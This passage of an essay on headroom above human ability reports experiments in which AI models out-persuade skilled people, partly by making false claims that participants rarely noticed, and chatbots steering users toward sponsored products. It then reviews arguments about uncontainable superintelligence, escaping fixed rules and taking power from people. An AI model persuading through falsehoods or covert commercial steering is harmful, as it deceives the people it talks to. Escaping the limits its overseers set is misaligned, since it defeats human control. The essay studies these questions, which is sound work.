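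Researchers have measured persuasion mostly by whether people change their opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled people, covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, then discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, without knowing which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the change with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

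| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best of 1,154 workers in a tournament | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraisers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | £30 an hour, prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
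| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points. The highest estimate for an individual human, a coached debater, was 9.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

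Most of the advantage came from speed. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. Speed decided the result here, although Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed it as irrelevant in most areas. But the experiment also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, so it did not test their prediction, which was about a team with simple tools. A team that shared the typing and had a file of ready-made arguments might have closed some of the gap.

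### What raised the effect, and what it cost

The extra words helped because they contained more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for 75%, so false claims apparently helped too. Participants rarely noticed the false claims, and whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no connection with the share of their partner's claims that were false. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate.

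An earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group, published in *Science* in 2025, found the same trade-off. It covered 19 models, 707 political issues and nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the study's main finding was that factual richness mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to the individual. It adds that other studies disagree about tailoring.

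Adding claims probably has diminishing returns, because the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims. Tripling the number from 12 to 37 added 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims in total. The AI already wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which take 8 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as many would take 24 minutes, longer than the whole 14-minute conversation. In a chat of that length, this method must therefore be fairly close to its limit, and a better persuader would have to choose its claims better or find another method.

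Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

### Acting against one's own interest

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When participants could donate again four and a half months later, the effect had disappeared.

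This doesn't test the prediction either, because giving a pound to charity costs even less than the £20 donation that Narayanan and Kapoor had already rejected as evidence. Shopping is a slightly better test, because the seller's interest can differ from the buyer's. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), about 61% of participants chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. Labelling the products as sponsored lowered the share to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. But when offered cash in place of the product, participants valued their choices at least as much as people no chatbot had tried to persuade. They may have really wanted the products, or the chatbot may have persuaded them so well that they only thought they did.

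A direct test would mean persuading people to do something that clearly harms them, such as handing over their savings, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve that. Measuring changes in opinion is a poor substitute. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that a conversation's effect on what people think may not predict its effect on what they do.

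Persuasion also has no agreed ceiling comparable to the true probabilities, which no forecaster can beat. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed and only 3.7 among those who already mostly agreed, partly because the latter had less room to move up the 0-to-100 scale. That limit comes from the questionnaire, so we can infer little from it about what a persuader could achieve with more time. The people in these experiments were strangers who met for a quarter of an hour, whereas friends, doctors and con artists build trust over months. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI add up or keep fading. Experienced salespeople and negotiators might also do better than the debaters, especially face to face.

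### The authors' position since 2025

Critics soon challenged the two predictions. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, counts them among the essay's claims that evidence has refuted or soon will. But Alexander, who usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote in July 2026 that he had thought about this prediction longer than any other of theirs without finding a decisive refutation.

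Narayanan and Kapoor have defended their wider argument more than these predictions. In a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that many limits on the power of AI lie outside the systems, so AI could not overcome them by improving its own design. They also accept that they may eventually have to revise parts of the framework. In a May 2026 post, they based their case on how slowly organisations adopt new technology and how well society can defend itself against misuse. Neither point requires people to be near the limit in forecasting or persuasion, so most of their argument could hold even if both predictions proved wrong.

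## Sorting domains by headroom: the arguments and their tests

Narayanan and Kapoor base their prediction about forecasting and persuasion on the rule that people are probably near the ceiling wherever chance causes most of the error. Other writers have proposed different rules for sorting tasks, most of them while asking how much a machine far cleverer than people could do. These rules can also be tested against the measured cases.

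### Rich domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if its possible strategies are too numerous and too irregularly arranged for us to search for all the best ones. We must also be unable to easily prove, from what we know about the domain, that some event can't happen or that some goal is out of reach. His examples run from tic-tac-toe as a set of abstract rules, through abstract chess and Go, to a real game of tic-tac-toe, the human brain, the Internet and the real world.

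A real game of tic-tac-toe comes after abstract Go because real players can do more than mark squares. Yudkowsky points out that a player in a real game of chess could annoy the opponent, bribe the referee, move pieces while nobody is looking, or make a badly designed circuit act as a radio and get onto the Internet. An evolutionary program that was supposed to design a circuit with a regular beat did once produce a radio instead, which picked up a beat from nearby computers. Yudkowsky concludes that almost all real problems are rich, or may be for all we know.

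Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a cleverer agent uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can do. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board, but the novice knows it won't knock over the pieces. An agent's strategies are hardest to anticipate when it knows facts that we don't. People in the 11th century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution because they lacked the physics that explains it.

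The measured cases show that a domain can meet one of Yudkowsky's conditions without the other. Nobody can search every code for a noisy channel, yet Shannon proved how good the best one can be. Whether a domain counts as rich can also change over time. Until November 2026 nobody could rule out a matrix multiplication exponent of 2, but mathematicians now know that the exponent is 9/4.

A rich domain need not have much headroom either. If we can't locate the ceiling, it may be far above us or only slightly above us. Abstract chess is too large for anyone to search, but the best engines may be close to perfect play. Yudkowsky's criterion is therefore better as a warning than as an estimate. It is a reminder for people who want to control a machine to notice whenever they assume its options are limited.

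The claim that almost all real problems are rich is hard to refute, because people who find no strategy outside the rules may have failed to think of one. Yudkowsky makes it more definite by giving at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence will be uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as reporting whether a mathematical statement has a proof. One test would be to ask experts to list every way a program could reach some goal in a real setting, and then let much stronger programs try thousands of times. If they never used a method missing from the list, one in three would look too high for settings of that kind. Chess matches can't test this, because the engines can only choose moves.

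### Grace's seven kinds of task

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts cautiously takes the sceptical side. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of objections to the argument that AI may destroy humanity, she calls it an open question how much headroom there is above human skill in the tasks that would matter. Her guess is "a lot", but she does not find it obvious. She expects little headroom in three kinds of task and a lot in four. The table pairs each with a measured case.

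| Kind of task | Headroom Grace expects | A measured case |
|---|---|---|
| People know what the best performance looks like and get close to it | Little | Rubik's Cube: 7% above the average optimum in turns |
| People already get most of the value | Little | Silicon solar cells: 96% of the limit |
| Doing better soon becomes intractable | Little | Evenly balanced forecasting questions: even an optimistic estimate leaves three-quarters of the error |
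| Only skill relative to a rival counts | A lot | Correspondence chess: almost every game ends in a draw |
| Twice as fast is twice as good, and thinking sets the pace | A lot | Persuasion by text: AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared at their speed |
| The optimum seems radically better than anything seen so far | A lot | Chess: perfect play is perhaps 660 to 1,160 rating points above Carlsen |
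| People use very inefficient methods | A lot | Arithmetic: a chip needs one operation where a brain may use 10^17 |

The competition row fits worst. Grace argues that extra skill stays valuable in a contest because the opponent keeps taking back what you have won. But in correspondence chess, hardly anybody can win when both sides use strong engines. A contest therefore keeps its headroom only while the better player can still turn an advantage into a win.

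The kinds also overlap. The Cube belongs in the first row if we count turns and in the fifth if we count seconds, so we have to decide what we value about a task before we can sort it.

One reply to Grace is that the danger doesn't depend on most tasks having headroom. It needs only a few valuable tasks with enough headroom to keep companies building stronger systems, and a lot of headroom in taking power from people. It wouldn't matter that forks are, as Grace thinks, already 95% as good as they can be. The reply is right that a few tasks would be enough. But nobody has measured the headroom in taking power, and defenders would have AI tools of their own. Grace argues that we should compare advanced AI with people who have such tools. Correspondence chess shows how much that can change the result, because people with engines are very hard to beat.

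### Would superintelligences simply draw?

People often argue that two superintelligences would draw every game of chess. Neither could then gain rating points from the other, so no engine could ever be rated a million. The rules of chess would limit its rating, however intelligent it was.

This argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on draws. In Hex the first player always wins under perfect play, so two perfect players who alternated going first would each score 50%. But, like Friedel's version, the argument doesn't show where the ceiling is, and those who use it usually accept that the ceiling in the real world could be enormously higher than in chess.

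A player in a lost position is certain to lose only if the opponent knows how to win. Some also argue that intelligence cannot rescue a lost position, and ask whether any program could beat an average player who has an extra queen. The Leela odds programs have come close to doing so. Playing without a queen against people missing only a knight, the program won most of its early challenge games, although these were very fast.

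### Straight lines and exponential inputs

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten drew a different argument from chess on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The ratings of the best programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of algorithms had grown exponentially. Felten asked what would happen if designing better machines worked the same way. If a machine's intelligence, I, improves at a rate proportional to log I, then after a time T it will have grown roughly as T × log T, so it rises only twentyfold between T = 10 and T = 100. Felten found this kind of diminishing return very plausible for machine design, but did not claim to know.

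Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), and found that the pattern extends beyond games. Computing power in these fields had grown by between 38% and 145% a year since 1990, and it accounted for half or more of the improvement in results. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses these findings to dispute the idea that self-improving machines would quickly become far more intelligent than people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument adds that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent if intelligence had kept pace.

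Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) records an objection from Felten's readers that a straight line in Elo represents exponential growth in quality. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and in Jones's experiments with Hex the odds of winning were roughly proportional to computing power. Measured by those odds, the returns to computing power did not diminish until play became perfect.

The apparent shape of recent progress in language models also depends on the measure. Progress looks linear on one index of general ability, but exponential when measured by how long a person would need for the longest tasks the models can complete. Neither measure shows how much faster a better machine designs its successor, which we would need to know to tell whether self-improvement would speed up or stall.

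Felten's line shows how fast programs improved rather than how good they could become, but it is also some evidence of headroom above the best people. Programs overtook the world champion in the 1990s, and their ratings kept rising at about the same pace for two more decades. If the champion had been close to the ceiling, the line would have flattened soon afterwards.

### Long horizons and poor feedback

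In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman sort tasks by how long it takes to find out whether the work is good. They expect AI to gain a large advantage in work such as software or bridge design, which anyone with the right training can judge when it is finished. They expect a much smaller advantage in the long-term strategy of companies and countries, because chaotic systems become unpredictable beyond some horizon and some problems are too computationally hard for any planner to solve exactly.

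Part of their evidence comes from the army entrance tests of Swedish men. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and the heads of companies with at least 250 employees only 0.85, yet the company heads earned three times as much. This is weak support because pay does not measure how well somebody does a job. The scores of company heads also rose with the size of the company, from 0.4 for the smallest group, which we would not expect if cognitive ability made no difference to running a company.

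Kaj Sotala made the main counterargument in 2016. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that although prediction has limits, people are not necessarily close to them. In the forecasting tournament that first identified superforecasters, their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead, so how far ahead forecasts remained useful depended partly on the forecaster.

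Sotala's paper also reviews research on where people become experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters repeatedly face similar problems and soon learn whether they were right. Parole officers and intelligence analysts often don't find out, and experienced people in such jobs may be little better than novices.

When a task lacks feedback, it may therefore be unpredictable, which leaves no headroom, or it may be learnable but nobody has had the chance to learn it. The only way to find out is to supply the feedback. The tournament did this for political forecasting and showed that there was headroom, because superforecasters outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information.

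### The range of human ability

Other arguments start from the differences between people. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes the view that the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. If so, a program that took decades to reach the level of an average person might overtake Einstein a day later, and the cleverest person would be barely nearer the top of the scale than an average one.

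AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that the human range is wide. Chess programs took about 40 years to rise from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the human scale. The page does not settle how far intelligence could extend above people, and the measured cases do not support inferring this from the width of the human range. Some readers have taken a wide range as a sign that champions must be near the top, while others think a scale that extends so far below champions must also extend far above them.

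| Task | Range among people | Gap above the best |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | A beginner would lose almost every game to Tinsley | At least about 12 rating points |
| Chess | About 2,000 rating points from beginner to Carlsen | About 660 to 1,160 points |
| Seeing a faint flash | 54 to 148 photons among Hecht's main observers | About tenfold |
| Matrix multiplication | Record exponents from 1990 to mid-2026 differ by less than 0.005 | 0.12 |

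Beginners and champions are far apart in both checkers and chess, but the best checkers player was close to perfect and the best chess player is not. In seeing a flash and multiplying matrices, the people tested perform at similar levels, and there is still a large gap between them and the theoretical optimum.

A popular claim is that Carlsen is closer to perfect play than to an ordinary player. It holds if an ordinary player is rated about 1000, 1,840 points below Carlsen, and perfect play is rated no higher than 4000. It fails if perfect play is rated above 5000, as straight-line extrapolations suggest, but those are the least reliable estimates.

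The range of human ability is a poor guide to headroom partly because harmful mutations contribute to it. AI Impacts explains that these mutations enter the population in every generation and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in ability whether intelligence was easy or hard to improve. Similarly, removing a random part from a machine usually makes it worse, but this doesn't show that adding a part would make it better.

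The range also depends on what we measure. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of every thousand people on many simple abilities, and found that the best were often only two or three times better. Larger differences can come from multiplying small ones. If the number of scientific papers a person writes depends on the product of five abilities, and one person is 2.5 times as good as another at each, that person will write 2.5⁵, or about 100, times as many papers.

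Training adds to the differences too. Most people can repeat only four or five digits backwards, but memory champions train to recall hundreds. A fairer test would compare how quickly people and animals learn the same new task. In one experiment from the 1960s, the task was to pick the odd object out of a group. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best people 138. The children were closer by ratio to the monkeys than to the best people, which goes against the view that all people are crowded at one point. But this is a single, old experiment on a very simple skill.

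### Google DeepMind's list of limits

In *From AGI to ASI* (June 2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if many copies work together. They also stress that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". The limits they list include the speed of light, the Landauer limit, problems that no computer can solve, imprecise measurements, and the time and energy it takes to move matter.

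They concede that the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. The measured cases support this, since a physical limit can be so far away that it is no useful guide to the next improvement, as with the Landauer limit and today's chips.

The report also describes a formal ceiling on intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of its co-authors, defined a score that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could represent, giving simpler tasks more weight. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but computers can only approximate it. Because the score is an average, AIXI's score doesn't set a ceiling for any particular task, such as chess or medicine.

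Genewein and colleagues also had to choose a human baseline for comparing people and machines. They define a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The date matters because the baseline would otherwise rise as tools improve, and people could match any machine by first building an equally good one.

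### From fixed rules to the world

Inferring from the draws in chess that more intelligence stops helping in the world assumes that a limit under fixed rules still applies when the rules can change, and often it does not. Shannon's formula limits an ordinary telephone channel to about 30,000 bits a second, but engineers later sent far more over the same copper wires by using a much wider range of frequencies. Shannon's proof was still correct, but the 30,000-bit limit applied only to the telephone channel's narrower range.

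Inferring an advantage outside a game from superhuman play within it is just as weak, because the skill may not transfer. Stockfish is several hundred Elo points stronger than Carlsen at chess, but this gives it no advantage over him in business.

People can also enforce rules. A referee, a locked room or a proof checker makes a real task more like the abstract one, so a ceiling calculated from the rules becomes a better guide. None of the measured cases shows how well people could enforce rules on something much cleverer than themselves.

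### From a physical limit to what thinking can close

Performance far below a physical limit can be improved, but not necessarily by more thinking. Engineers already know, for example, that a single carbon nanotube is more than ten times as strong as the best fibre spun from nanotubes. To close that gap, they have to learn to make long, well-aligned tubes in bulk, which takes experiments and machinery as well as ideas.

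Genewein and colleagues call one version of this problem the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI might propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but somebody still has to test them in experiments, which can go no faster than the chemical reactions or living organisms involved. If a project takes 20 days of thinking and 80 days of experiments, making the thinking instantaneous would make the project only 1.25 times faster.

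Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If the researchers chose them well enough to need only half as many, the same project would finish 2.5 times faster, in 40 days. Fleishman's group designed enzymes by computer, and one was about 100 times better than earlier designs, which suggests that gains of this kind are possible.

The balance differs from field to field. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company with enough computing power could start 18 times as many AI researchers within hours or weeks, but it couldn't build chip factories that fast. Mathematics needs no factories and few experiments, which may be one reason a model could make more progress on matrix multiplication in weeks than people had made in decades. Grace's description of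 how a world with little headroom might look includes a brief golden age of science, after which progress is very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck. She does not count medicine among those fields.

### From a small gap to a small advantage

Even if people are near the ceiling, the remaining gap may matter a great deal. Suppose a market gives each of a series of events a 50% chance, and a forecaster knows that the true chance is 54%. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.2484 against the market's 0.25, an improvement of less than 1%. If the forecaster bets 8% of their money on each event at even odds, 1,000 independent bets will typically multiply their money by about 25, with about a 10% chance of losing money overall.

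The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar point about design. His example, given in another *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, is that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, but the computers he designed were vastly better than an average person's designs. One objection is that Turing did not start from nothing. Grace argues that most human power comes from knowledge that people have shared and accumulated. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. On this view, much of the difference between designs comes from the knowledge designers inherit.

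Small advantages also disappear when everybody has them. Grace imagines brilliant AI prosecutors facing equally brilliant AI defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. The forecaster's advantage would also disappear if many people knew that the true chance was 54%, because their bets would push the price up to 54%.
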